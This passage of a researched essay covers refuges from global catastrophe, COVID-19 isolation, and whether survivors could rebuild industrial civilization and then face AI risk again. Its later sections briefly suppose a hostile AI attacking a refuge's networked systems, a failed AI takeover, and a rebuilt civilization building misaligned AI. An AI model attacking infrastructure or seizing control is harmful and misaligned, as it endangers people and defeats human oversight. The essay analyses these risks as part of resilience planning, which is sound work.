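| Filtered shelter | Airborne pathogen | About a year for each year's food | 4–6 | About $8,000–16,000 a person |
| Deep underground refuge | Long contamination of the surface | Years or decades, if food, cooling and spare parts hold out | About 100 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
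| Island nation | Pandemic or nuclear winter | Indefinitely, if it can replace its imports | Thousands to millions | Mostly lost trade and travel |
| Nuclear submarine | Short-lived dangers at the surface | About 90 days | Over 100 | Over $4 billion new |
| Off-world base | Disasters confined to Earth | Only as long as supplies arrive, for now | About 1,000 in one detailed study | Unknown |

The case for a filtered shelter rests on a calculation of how well it must clean its air. In *Last line of defense*, Horn assumes that mirror bacteria could become as common as microbes in the worst dust storms on record, about 10 million per cubic metre. A shelter for four people would draw in up to 100,000 cubic metres of air a year, containing about a trillion bacteria. Horn cautiously assumes that a single bacterium could kill everyone inside, and he accepts a 1% chance of that. The filters can therefore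 let through no more than 1 bacterium in 100 trillion.

Horn would do this by passing the air through several high-grade filters in a row. The best evidence comes from Cold War tests at Los Alamos of filters meant to catch plutonium dust. On average, 1 particle in a trillion got through, and in the worst case 1 in 10 billion. If a trillion bacteria reached the filters each year, about one would get through at the average rate and about a hundred at the worst. Horn is fairly certain that filters can do better, but he is extrapolating beyond the tests.

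The people inside would find it hard to leave. The best suits Horn found reduce exposure by a factor of about 50,000, so anyone who spent an hour outside at the assumed concentration would still inhale more than 100 bacteria. The shelter also has to expel up to 50 litres of waste a day without letting anything flow back in. Strong wind could push outside air through small gaps, so the inflatable structure has to stand inside a garage, barn or warehouse.

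Horn's estimate of less than $10,000 a person covers only materials. The materials for a shelter with power, water, a year's food, one protective suit and a decontamination unit cost $46,400, or $7,733 each for six people. The first commercial model holds four, which would raise the cost of materials to $11,000 each. Buying the shell at its $39,000 retail price and adding the other items would bring the total to about $15,700 each. Another year's food would add $1,200 a person.

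A reader objected that the main danger from mirror bacteria is the damage they could do to crops and ecosystems, which a shelter wouldn't prevent. Horn accepts that people couldn't simply wait for the problem to go away, but sees shelters as a way to keep some people alive while others work on a solution. He thinks masks would be the better defence against a fast-spreading pandemic, and early detection against one that spreads silently. Filtered shelters therefore suit only some threats, and an AI-designed virus that passed from person to person would probably need a different defence.

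Islands are useful in more kinds of disaster. Boyd and Wilson ranked Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Japan and Cuba highest for pandemics. They also found that COVID-19 took longer to reach islands that were more remote and had fewer visitors, according to a Newswise summary. In a later study of nuclear winter, they chose Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu because these countries could probably still feed themselves with much less sunlight. New Zealand, which they examined in detail, has plenty of food but depends on imported fuel and machine parts.

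Baum and Adams's figures allow a rough check of the pandemic ranking. By January 2022, New Zealand had recorded about 1 COVID-19 death per 100,000 people, and Australia, Iceland and Japan between 10 and 15 each. But Cuba, also in the top five, had 74, and Trinidad and Tobago, in the top ten, had 228, close to the 255 in the United States. Geography evidently gave these countries a chance to keep the virus out, but not all of them managed to.

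Turchin and Green's ideal refuge is much smaller. It is an island thousands of kilometres from any large settlement, with between 100 and 1,000 people and a mountain high enough for them to escape a tsunami. They warn that an airstrip would make it easier for disease to arrive, and that migrating birds could bring flu even without one. They think only a few of the world's roughly one million islands would qualify. A village of that size might survive for generations, but unlike a country such as New Zealand, it could hardly make medicines or turbines.

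A submarine's reactor can run for many years, and the crew can make air and fresh water from the sea, so food runs out first. A 90-day supply would last through the worst of the fallout from a nuclear war, but not through a nuclear winter. A new American attack submarine costs more than $4 billion, or about $30 million for each of its roughly 130 places. Turchin and Green prefer to convert existing submarines and prepare an island where the survivors could land.

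A refuge in space would be the most isolated kind and would need the most equipment. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1% a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident each year, mostly to replace worn-out equipment. Making it on site would raise the settlement's average power use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. If Earth sent 3,000 tonnes a year, wear would lengthen construction from 9 years to about 13. At 1,000 tonnes a year, construction would never finish, because equipment would wear out as fast as it arrived.

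Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in low gravity, either. Turyshev considers settlements that depend on Earth a realistic goal, but says that full independence "cannot yet be dated". Baum and colleagues suggest saving money by adding refuges to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway. Until a base can do without deliveries, a catastrophe on Earth would also doom its residents, whether or not an AI could follow them.

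### What happened during COVID-19

COVID-19 was the closest thing to a real test of a refuge. Baum and Adams studied China and Western Australia, which kept the virus rare for about two years. By January 2022, Western Australia had recorded 49 cases per 100,000 people, against about 8,000 in New South Wales. China had recorded 9, against about 19,600 in the United States. Outside observers doubted the Chinese figures, and one group of modellers estimated that the true rate was nearer 1,400. By the same group's estimates, the American rate was still about 70 times higher than China's.

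Neither China nor Western Australia is an island. The pandemic started in China, which has the world's longest land border, shared with 14 countries. China kept infections low with strict quarantine for arrivals, mass testing and lockdowns. When two migrants brought the virus across the border from Myanmar, officials tested more than 280,000 local people. Western Australia relied on its remoteness, its hard borders, including with the rest of Australia, and its long experience of keeping out pests and diseases.

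Western Australia could also afford to keep its borders closed. Mining makes up 47% of its economy, and the state could export iron ore while letting in very few people. It was the only Australian state whose economy grew in 2019–20. The tourism industry was among the strongest advocates of reopening. Both places traded heavily throughout, which makes them open refuges in Baum and Adams's sense and gives some hope that a refuge could support people elsewhere.

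Western Australia stopped being a refuge largely by choice. By early 2022 most people there were vaccinated, which made infection less dangerous, and keeping out the highly infectious Omicron variant would have required even stricter isolation. Cases began to rise after the state relaxed its border rules slightly in February, and it reopened on 2 March. China kept its zero-COVID policy, and a lockdown in Shanghai that spring was so strict that it caused food shortages. The government dropped most of the policy in December 2022, after widespread outbreaks and protests, and most of the population caught the virus within about two months.

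Baum and Adams chose these two places because they had the lowest case rates among those compared. The study therefore shows that a large region can protect itself, but not how often an attempt succeeds. COVID-19 was also mild compared with the pandemics that refuges are supposed to survive. Fear of a deadlier disease would make people more willing to keep the borders shut, as Baum and Adams point out, but an outbreak inside could kill the people who run the quarantine. Baum and Adams suspect that only a closed refuge might work against anything as infectious as Omicron. They also caution that the evidence is of little use for judging bunkers or bases in space, because China and Western Australia began isolating only after the pandemic had started.

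### The people inside

Someone has to decide who gets a place. The planners of a permanently occupied refuge could choose people in advance, with a balance of ages, sexes and skills, but only from those willing to live there. If people came only after a warning, the planners would get whoever could travel in time, and would have to quarantine them or turn away the sick. Turchin and Green accept that an island might have to defend itself against refugees, because any of them could be infected.

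*The Bunker Fallacy* (SimonKS, 2024) argues that a bunker is a complicated system that nobody can fully test until the catastrophe happens. It proposes building underground facilities beneath an existing town with a good school. In ordinary times, the facilities would grow food, treat water and generate power for the town. The townspeople would find the faults while there was still time to fix them, and would already know their neighbours. A commenter replied that people would come and go every day, so a virus with a long incubation period could be inside before anyone noticed.

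A sealed refuge is harder to govern than a town. A billionaire may own the bunker, but legal ownership would mean little without courts, and whoever controlled the food, the door and the weapons would hold the real power. Residents also couldn't move away after a quarrel, and expelling a violent resident might kill them. The residents would do better to agree beforehand on who decides such matters, including when to open the door, and on how to replace that person.

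The closest experiment with a sealed community was Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in the Arizona desert. Eight volunteers lived there from 1991 to 1993 and grew most of their own food. They were often hungry, and they split into two groups of four that barely spoke to each other. Microbes in the soil used up so much oxygen that the managers had to pump more in from outside. The volunteers finished the two years, but unlike people hiding from a catastrophe, they knew when their stay would end and that they could leave if they had to.

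Horn expects months or years in a filtered shelter to be much harder than the COVID-19 lockdowns, and says the experience of living there still needs to be tested. Researchers have paid little attention to the subject. Judging by their titles, only 2 of the 27 posts that EA Forum lists under refuges are mainly about how the people inside would get along.

### Machines that work without the outside world

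A refuge from an AI disaster has to keep working when computer networks fail or are used to attack it. Modern ventilation, power and door systems often depend on software that downloads updates or checks a licence over the internet, so a faulty update like CrowdStrike's could shut them down. A refuge needs control systems that run entirely on site, manual switches for the fans, pumps and doors, and copies of all the software on computers that have never gone online. A simple test would be to cut every outside connection for a month and see what stops working.

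Residents would still need news from outside. A radio that only receives wouldn't reveal their location, as a transmitter could. If it isn't connected to the refuge's computers, a hostile AI can't use it to attack those computers. Broadcasts could be faked, so residents could also test air samples or send out a scout. Newswise reports that Boyd and Wilson recommend off-grid communications for whole islands too, along with stronger community ties to limit conflict and disinformation.

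Spare parts may set the final limit. Turyshev gives a simple formula for how long a settlement can survive without imports:

*(stock − minimum safe stock) ÷ net loss per year*

The formula applies separately to every essential item, and the first to run out sets the limit for the whole settlement, because extra steel can't replace a missing sensor.

The same logic applies to a bunker, where small risks for each part add up. Suppose a refuge depends on 100 kinds of part, and each kind fails at random about once every five years. With four spares of each, the supply of any one kind has a 95% chance of lasting ten years, but the chance that all 100 last is under 0.5%. With eight spares of each, it rises to about 98%. This assumes that failures are independent, but a manufacturing defect could ruin every spare at once.

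One commenter on *The Bunker Fallacy* compared a basic emergency radio with a smartphone. The smartphone is useful every day, so its owner soon notices when it breaks, but it can fail in many more ways. The radio is cheap enough to keep several. SimonKS suggested in reply that a refuge should use only things its people could make there from materials they have. No small group could make a computer chip, so a strict version of the rule would limit them to hand pumps, mechanical valves and simple motors. A more practical version would allow computers while they last but make sure nobody dies when the last one fails.

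## Would the survivors rebuild an industrial civilization?

Survivors of a collapse would have to maintain their population, learn or relearn to farm, and then rebuild industry, and they might manage one of these steps but fail at the next. There is less historical evidence for each successive step. Small populations have often survived and many peoples have taken up farming, but industry has started from scratch only once.

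### How few people are enough?

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez examines three collapse scenarios of increasing severity in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. She assumes a minimum viable population of 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. The higher figure is about one in eight million of the people alive today.

Smaller groups suffer more from inherited disease but don't necessarily die out. Their children are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents. Rodriguez's example is the Ashkenazi Jews, who number about 10 million and descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited illnesses, yet their population grew quickly. The founders lived among and traded with much larger populations, so we can learn about genetic risk from their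 case, but little about whether 350 people could feed themselves alone.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, cooling, perhaps a lingering pathogen | Fairly unlikely |

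She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. These are personal judgements, and she spent only an hour or so on some of the questions behind them.

Rodriguez's main reason for optimism is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and humanity would go extinct only if all of them died out. Suppose 800,000 people live in 80 groups of 10,000 whose fates are independent. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^80, or 45%. If each group's chance is 90%, the highest figure she finds believable for a group of that size, the chance that all of them die out falls to about 1 in 5,000.

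She acknowledges that the groups' fates would not be fully independent. If there were a 5% chance that a shared cause, such as a pathogen that stayed in the soil, would kill them all, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were.

A refuge would add one more group to the calculation. If it had a 50% chance of surviving, independent of what happened to the other groups, it would halve the risk of extinction. The risk would fall from 45% to 22% in the pessimistic case, but only from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 in the other case. Refuges therefore matter most to this first step when the people outside number in the tens of thousands or fewer.

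Scattered survivors would also have to find one another. If 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have an area about the size of Oxfordshire. Rodriguez expects many to meet anyway, at rivers and in the cities they searched for supplies. Cars would run for about five years, until the petrol went off, and people could light fires on high ground or repair radios. She worries more that groups would avoid one another for fear of infection, which would be reasonable after an engineered plague, though she doubts that thousands of groups would all stay apart for a generation.

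### Feeding themselves

Survivors would start with whatever food was left in shops and grain stores. Rodriguez estimates that this would feed several billion people for between a few months and a year, and she expects a violent struggle over it. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would last 50 years if nothing spoiled, but spoilage would probably limit them to somewhat more than a decade. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* (2014) is a manual for rebuilding civilization, calls the time when survivors can live on leftover supplies the grace period.

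People can fail to learn even when they have time and supplies. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived well. In Australia, the explorers Burke and Wills died in an area where the local people could feed themselves. One of the few foods there was a plant called nardoo, which depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless it is prepared in a particular way.

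Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook for the facts that would have saved such explorers and found nearly all of those facts, or close substitutes. The handbook would help only survivors who had a copy and were strong enough to use it. Her better argument is that one to two billion people already depend on small farms. She expects at least 50 million of them to have the skills and land to keep farming after a collapse that killed half of humanity but did not change the climate.

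If people lost farming altogether, history suggests that they would regain it. After the last ice age, people in several regions took it up independently within about 5,000 years of one another. But Gowdy (2019) argues in *Our hunter-gatherer future* that people lived by hunting and gathering for most of about 300,000 years, and began farming only after an unprecedented combination of warm and stable climate began some 12,000 years ago. A lasting change in the climate could prevent farming from returning.

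In 2022 Rodriguez posted an older draft, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, and warned that parts of it were probably badly wrong. She now thinks lasting stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote it, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years than it was for the first farmers.

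The survivors would already have wheat, rice and potatoes, a large advantage over those first farmers, who had to turn wild grasses into crops over many generations. Many commercial varieties are hybrids whose offspring grow unevenly, though, so people who saved seed from them would get worse harvests until they found older varieties.

### Would a hundred people have to start as foragers?

Robin Hanson was more pessimistic because he started from the smallest case. His *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), a draft of the chapter in which he proposed refuges, describes how societies slowly built up many kinds of capital and matched them carefully to one another. A tractor, for example, produces nothing without diesel, tyres and a mechanic. A large enough shock can therefore cut production by much more than the share of people or machines it destroys.

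Robin Hanson wrote, in a passage he later quoted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a hundred people could not support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. They might have to hunt and gather until there were enough of them to farm, and could consider industry only once the farming population was large and dense. If so, a lathe or a generator would be of little use to them, because it would wear out many generations before there were enough people to replace it.

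Simple growth rates support his view on timing. Britain had about 7 million people in 1750, around the start of its industrial revolution. The table shows how many years a group would need to reach that size.

| Starting group | Growing 1% a year | Growing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 1,120 years | 560 years |
| 10,000 people | 660 years | 330 years |
| 800,000 people | 220 years | 110 years |

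Even 1% is fast by the standards of the distant past, though clean water and some knowledge of germs would help. One reader of Rodriguez's draft wondered whether people used to small families would have enough children at all. (Britain also drew on trade with much of the world, so 7 million may be too low a target.)

Small groups also lose skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains that most learners end up slightly worse than their teachers, and that only a large population reliably produces a few who are better. People on the Torres Islands in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. A hundred people handing down metalworking for a thousand years would face the same problem in each of about forty generations.

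The beginning of Hanson's sequence is less convincing. A family with steel spades and a sack of seed potatoes can grow food without belonging to a farming society, and a plague would leave millions of spades behind. But a group of 100 couldn't spare many people to be smiths, doctors or teachers. According to Rodriguez, one farm worker using crop rotation and simple fertilisers could feed five other people. A town of 10,000 would then need about 1,700 farm workers, leaving thousands of people for other trades. A group of 100 would need 17, and the few dozen remaining adults would have to do everything else.

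The argument therefore fits the sole-survivor case much better than other collapses. If 800,000 people were left, many would already be farmers, as Beckstead objected. The largest groups could start with fields and workshops, and might keep some machines running until they could make replacement parts.

### Why industry began only once

Britain industrialized in the eighteenth century, and other countries followed its example. Nobody can judge from this single case how much luck was involved. Rodriguez points out that ideas and goods already travelled widely by then, so there would have been only one industrial revolution whether the conditions for it were common or rare.

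Some historians think other societies came close to industrializing. The Roman Empire had growing trade, property rights and rising coal production. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, movable type and water-powered textile machines, and its farm output grew faster than its population. Historians who think a large market is enough tend to believe both nearly industrialized. Others think industry also needed plentiful resources, or a culture and institutions that rewarded invention.

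Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, is the best-known defender of the cultural explanation of industrialization. Beckstead also took this explanation seriously. Mokyr points to rare practices among educated Europeans, who came to believe that the study of nature should be useful, shared their findings across borders, and worked with craftsmen who could apply them.

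But Mokyr's claim is about how people discovered new methods, and survivors would be copying known ones. Japan industrialized within about two generations after 1868 without having lived through Europe's scientific revolution, although it could buy machines and hire foreign teachers. Survivors would have to learn from broken machines and books. So Mokyr's claim is most worrying if the collapse lasts long enough for people to stop reading, or to stop believing that what the books describe ever worked.

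### Coal, scrap and books

The early industrial countries used up much of the easiest coal, oil and ore, but Rodriguez thinks enough remains to industrialize again. In 2018 one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice what Great Britain mined in 1850. Survivors could mine such a seam without deep shafts, but they would need to live near it or have a way to move the coal.

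Survivors could also use charcoal, which burns hotter and is renewable but takes a lot of forest to produce. If a hectare of managed woodland yields a tonne of charcoal a year, replacing the energy Britain got from coal in 1850 would take about 400,000 square kilometres of woodland, or twice the area of Great Britain. A small population in an overgrown world would have enough trees, but it would soon need coal again if it grew and industrialised.

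Metal would be easier to get than it was the first time. The world's buildings, vehicles and machines contain tens of billions of tonnes of steel, which is more than 10,000 tonnes for each of 800,000 survivors. Melting scrap aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make it from ore. Some other materials would be harder to get. Sulphur, for example, is needed to make the acid used in fertilisers and batteries, but people have emptied most of the accessible volcanic deposits, so survivors would have to extract it from pyrite. Rodriguez guesses that the disadvantage of worse natural resources and the advantage of leftover materials would nearly cancel out, though she is less confident about a civilization that had collapsed many times.

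Knowledge seems more likely to survive than machines. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Some 700,000 are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and about 80,000 are in very dry countries unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war, where paper could last for centuries. Europeans were unable to make Roman concrete for over a thousand years, even though the Pantheon was still standing, but they had no manual for it. Skills learned through practice, such as surgery, are in more danger because textbooks alone can't teach them.

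### How long would it take?

Rodriguez treats the return of industry as a race against natural extinction. Suppose the right conditions appear at random after an average wait of *m* years, while natural disasters have a chance *h* of ending humanity in any year. The chance that industry comes first is then

*1 ÷ (1 + h × m)*

Her best guess for the wait is 10,000 years if farming returns quickly, and about 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She also considers 300,000 years, roughly the time from the origin of the species to industry. She sets *h* at either 1 in 14,000, close to the highest rate compatible with how long *Homo sapiens* has lasted, or 1 in 870,000, based on the longer record of the genus *Homo*.

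| Average wait for industry | Chance of recovery, extinction risk 1 in 870,000 a year | Chance of recovery, extinction risk 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 99% | 58% |
| 90,000 years | 91% | 13% |
| 300,000 years | 74% | 4.5% |

She then argues that survivors would be 3 to 90 times faster than their ancestors, which shortens the 10,000 years to between 100 and 3,700, and the 90,000 to between 1,000 and 33,000. At the lower extinction rate, these two cases together give her headline range of 97% to 99.99%. The speed-up is a product of several guesses, including factors of 1.1 to 2 for books, 1.1 to 3 for faster population growth, and 5 to 10 for surviving institutions and values. She calls the last factor, which is the largest, very speculative. Without it, recovery could be between about half as fast and nine times as fast as the first time.

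The calculation also leaves out the danger that now worries her most, a climate too hostile for farming, which would make the wait far longer than any in the table. The extinction rates come from a species spread across several continents, and a few thousand people in one valley would be more exposed. Still, one of her critics, the reader who worried about family size, expected most collapsed societies to be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years.

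### Preparing in advance

Resilient foods are those that people could still produce if sunlight or normal farming failed, such as seaweed, mushrooms grown on wood, or the bacteria that García Martínez and colleagues recommended for Mars. Rodriguez reports that David Denkenberger, who directs a nonprofit that develops these foods, does not expect humanity to fall below the minimum viable population even in fairly extreme cases of blocked sunlight. If he is right, the main value of resilient foods would be saving many more people than that minimum, which would also preserve more skills.

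Foods produced without sunlight would help more in some AI-driven disasters than in others. Their developers have nuclear winter in mind. In a long blackout the sun would still shine, and bacteria that need electricity and steel tanks would be no help. Manure, hand tools, working animals and seed that breeds true would help survivors farm.

The Svalbard vault holds over a million seed samples, typically of about 500 seeds each. If every wheat seed returned thirty, 500 would become 13.5 million after three harvests, enough to sow about four hectares. Survivors could sow that area sooner with grain already in barns. A vault is more useful when a particular crop has been lost, for instance to a new plant disease, or when breeders need an old trait. The Svalbard vault is also on an Arctic island that few survivors could reach.

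Dartnell's manual covers the skills in between, such as making soap from ash and oil, treating bone with acid for fertiliser, firing clay into bricks for a better kiln, and distilling useful chemicals from heated wood. There are encouraging examples of people improvising technology. Prisoners of war built radios from razor blades and pencil lead, civilians in the Bosnian war made floating generators out of car alternators, and in the 1980s a machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. But all of these people grew up in industrial societies and used materials left over from them, and no one has tried the whole sequence without such materials. Some steps are also slow. It took 200 to 300 years of improvement to make the first precise metal screw, so a salvaged one could be more useful than a chapter on how to make it.

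Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, propose keeping an archive on the Moon, updated from Earth by laser. They estimate that 30 million books would take up about 60 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of ordinary hard drives. People on Earth could not read the archive, which is meant for settlers already living on the Moon. The paper concedes that its value depends on those settlers being self-sufficient.

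Ezell and colleagues also note that survivors may not know that archives on Earth exist. One project stores ceramic tablets in a salt mine, where they could last for many thousands of years but be found too late to help. Printed copies of a good manual in thousands of schools and town halls would decay sooner, but people would find them while they still remembered what machines such as generators were for.

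### A model of collapse and recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis try to quantify such preparations in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (April 2026). They simulate ten imagined futures for civilization over 1,000 years, 200 times each. In each simulated year, technology grows a little and a stock of resources shrinks. The civilization collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes.

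The recovery delay is the number of years between a collapse and the return of activity. The recovery fraction is the share of the original resources available at that point. The main result is the duty cycle, the share of the 1,000 years in which civilization is active.

One of the ten futures is a low-impact society that lives close to the land. It starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After another 100 years it recovers a tenth of its original stock, which lasts 24 years before it collapses again, and this cycle repeats. Over 1,000 years the society is active about 38% of the time, the lowest of the ten.

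Blanco and colleagues find that the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use usually matter most, with sharp thresholds where a small improvement has a large effect. The delay can matter more than that suggests. In the low-impact society, raising the recovery fraction from 0.1 to 0.8 would increase the active share to about 70%, while cutting the delay from 100 years to 5 would increase it to about 87%. With the shorter delay, the society would still collapse 27 times, so the active share is a poor guide to what survivors would care about.

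The model cannot show whether survivors would rebuild, because its equations restore resources after every collapse. It also cannot show how much an archive would help. The researchers present manuals and seed vaults as ways to raise the recovery fraction, but that link is their interpretation. The quantity that stands for technology surviving a collapse has a "negligible effect" on the results, since nothing else in the model depends on technology. The researchers say that their recovery values are assumptions, not observations. The model is useful for seeing how assumptions combine. For example, a society in the model that uses its reserves slowly benefits more from the same recovery.

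### If AI caused the collapse

Survivors of an AI-driven disaster might inherit working AI. Anyone can download some models and run them on a single offline computer, which a solar panel could power. A model could answer survivors' questions about a particular broken pump in their own language. That might ease a problem Blanco and colleagues raise, that people who find a store of knowledge may be unable to make sense of it. Nobody has tested this use, so any estimate of how much it would speed up recovery is a guess. The nearest evidence is the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI gave beginners no clear advantage in finishing hands-on laboratory work.

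The help would also run out, because no small society could make new chips. If a tenth of the surviving computers failed each year, about 350 out of every 1,000 would still work after ten years, and about 5 after fifty. It would make sense to spend those decades training people and copying the most useful answers onto paper.

After a failed AI takeover, people might reasonably refuse to use any machines, since they could not tell which ones were safe. Rodriguez doubts that a general rejection of technology would last, because every group would have to forgo its benefits for centuries. A ban on AI alone would be easier to keep, since steam engines and antibiotics don't depend on it. It is less clear whether that ban would last once people had computers again.

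Automation before a catastrophe could hurt recovery more than surviving AI models could help it. Suppose 82,000 people in the world have some essential skill, and a catastrophe kills 99.99% of humanity at random. About eight of them would be expected to survive, with about a 1 in 4,000 chance that none would. If automation had already cut their number to 8,200, fewer than one would be expected to survive, and the chance of losing them all would be 44%. These figures are invented, and the idea that AI will shrink trades such as grid control or toolmaking this much is conjecture. But a refuge could cheaply reduce the risk by choosing residents who still do such work by hand and having them teach it.

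## Would a rebuilt civilization face the same danger from AI again?

A ban on AI would be tested only once survivors had rebuilt enough industry to make chips, when they could build the same dangerous systems again. A civilization that recovered would therefore have to get through the same danger again.

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the gap between these two wars was much larger than the gap between peace and the war with survivors. This ranking makes sense if the surviving 1% would probably reach the future humanity would have had without the war, and less sense if they would face the same danger again with worse odds.

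### Civilization as a chain of states

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, by the EA Forum writer Arepo, proposes a way to put numbers on this question. It lists the states a civilization can be in and gives each possible move between them a probability. After a severe catastrophe, people struggle to survive, then settle into preindustrial life, then industrialize. Next they enter the time of perils, when they can destroy their own civilization or build a misaligned AI. From there they can go extinct, fall back to an earlier state, or found self-sufficient settlements on other planets and eventually around other stars, which Arepo treats as lasting safety. The model is a Markov chain, meaning that the odds of the next move depend only on the present state, not on how people got there.

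In the simplest version, the cyclical model, every civilization has the same odds at the same level of technology, however many have fallen before it. In the decay model, the odds can change with the number of earlier collapses, because each civilization uses up the most accessible resources. Arepo suspects, for example, that people would run out of phosphorus reserves, which farmers need for fertiliser, after two or three restarts.

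The perils-focused model treats every year of technological progress as a separate state, so even a small setback can matter. Suppose the chance of a collapse is 0.2% a year, and an economic depression sets the world back ten years. Humanity then spends ten extra years in danger, which adds about a 2% chance of collapse. If a collapse lowers the chance of eventual success by 20%, the depression reduces the expected value of the future by about 0.4%.

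Under the decay model, if scarce resources limit how many times people can start again, leaving survivors usable metal and phosphorus matters more than leaving them an archive that speeds recovery by a few centuries. A nuclear war that used up those resources would also be worse than a plague that killed as many people but left the resources intact.

Arepo admits that the models treat AI crudely. He left it that way partly because other people had studied AI more closely and could enter their own estimates. The models also don't account for changes in people's values after a catastrophe.

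### What a collapse costs

A small example shows how much depends on the later attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of reaching lasting safety, a 20% chance of ending in a collapse and a 30% chance of ending in extinction or some other permanent loss. After a collapse, the survivors rebuild 80% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Count a safe future as 1 and everything else as 0, and let *V* be the expected value at the start of an attempt. If every attempt has the same odds, then

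*V = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 × V*

The 0.5 is the chance of succeeding directly. The other term is the chance of collapsing and then rebuilding, multiplied by *V* because people who rebuild are back where they started. This gives 0.84 × *V* = 0.5, so *V* is 0.595. Just after a collapse, people still have to rebuild, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.595 = 0.476. The collapse has lowered the expected value by 0.119, or 20%. When all attempts are equally good, this percentage equals the chance of failing to rebuild.

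If the second attempt succeeds only 30% of the time and there is no third, the expected value after a collapse is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Before a collapse, it is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.548. The collapse therefore lowers the expected value by 0.308, or about 56%.

Parfit's ranking holds in the first case, where a collapse loses 20% of the future's expected value and extinction would lose the other 80%. It reverses in the second case because a collapse loses more than half. If a refuge's people are the only survivors and have the same 80% chance of rebuilding, turning an extinction into a collapse saves 80% of the future's expected value in the first case but only 44% in the second.

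In *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, Arepo describes two calculators he built so that people could try their own numbers. One of his early estimates gave humanity a 52% chance of becoming an interstellar civilization, falling to 23% from a preindustrial state and 28% from a future time of perils. On those numbers, a fall to preindustrial life would reduce the chance by 29 percentage points. That is 56% of the loss from extinction, the same share as in the invented example.

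Most of that loss, 0.24 out of 0.29, comes from having worse odds in the next time of perils. Getting back to that stage accounts for the other 0.05. If Arepo is right, research on only whether survivors would rebuild leaves out most of the problem. But he warns against taking the estimate too seriously, and says that other people who used the calculator got very different results.

### Would the next attempt have worse odds?

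Arepo expects worse odds mainly because each civilization takes the easiest resources first. He compares this to people who live off one enormous apple tree and need a taller ladder each time they pick a layer bare. If they lose their ladders, they have to start again with no low fruit.

Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, turns this into a formula. Let *r* be the yearly chance that people use a technology that destroys their civilization, and *N* the number of years between inventing such technologies and settling other stars. The chance of getting through is then

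*(1 − r)^N*

Scarcer resources slow progress, so Arepo multiplies *N* by a "friction" factor after each collapse. The table shows the formula's results for a time of perils that lasts 120 years. He dates the current time of perils from the first nuclear bombs in 1945, so about 40 years of it remain.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Now | Second attempt, no friction | Friction of 1.4 | Friction of 4 | Friction of 16 |
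|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 89% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 70% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 14% | 6% | under 0.1% | practically none |

A rebuilt civilization would have worse odds than ours even if resources were no scarcer, because humanity has already come through 80 dangerous years and the new civilization would have to live through its own version of them. At a yearly risk of 1.6%, those extra years alone lower the chance of getting through the danger from 52% to 14%.

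Arepo thinks it is hard to estimate friction even to within a factor of ten. Rodriguez expected leftover materials to nearly cancel out the poorer natural resources. Arepo replies that people would get this benefit only once, and that much of the world's refined metal would corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years. In his earlier post, he says a long gap also has advantages, because after 10,000 years forests would have regrown and much of the extra carbon dioxide would have left the air.

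The formula fits some dangers better than others. Nuclear war is possible every year, so a slower recovery means more exposure to it. The danger from AI may be more like a single difficult step, and a slower recovery would give people more time to prepare for it.

Suppose a civilization that takes 120 years to redevelop advanced AI has a 70% chance of handling it safely, and one that takes 240 years has an 80% chance. If other dangers add up to a 0.1% risk of destruction each year, the chance of surviving both AI and the other dangers is about 62% for the fast civilization and 63% for the slow one. At 0.3% a year, it is 49% for the fast one and 39% for the slow one. Slower progress in computing therefore helps only if the other dangers are fairly small.

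Arepo accepts that his argument is irrelevant if advanced AI arrives within about a decade, causes extinction if it goes wrong, and solves every other problem if it goes right. He argues that the less confident someone is in each of these conditions, the more they should worry about a collapse.

### Would survivors learn from an AI disaster?

Survivors of an AI disaster would know for certain that AI can cause one, which nobody can know today. That might lead them to ban the technology, or at least to develop it more carefully.

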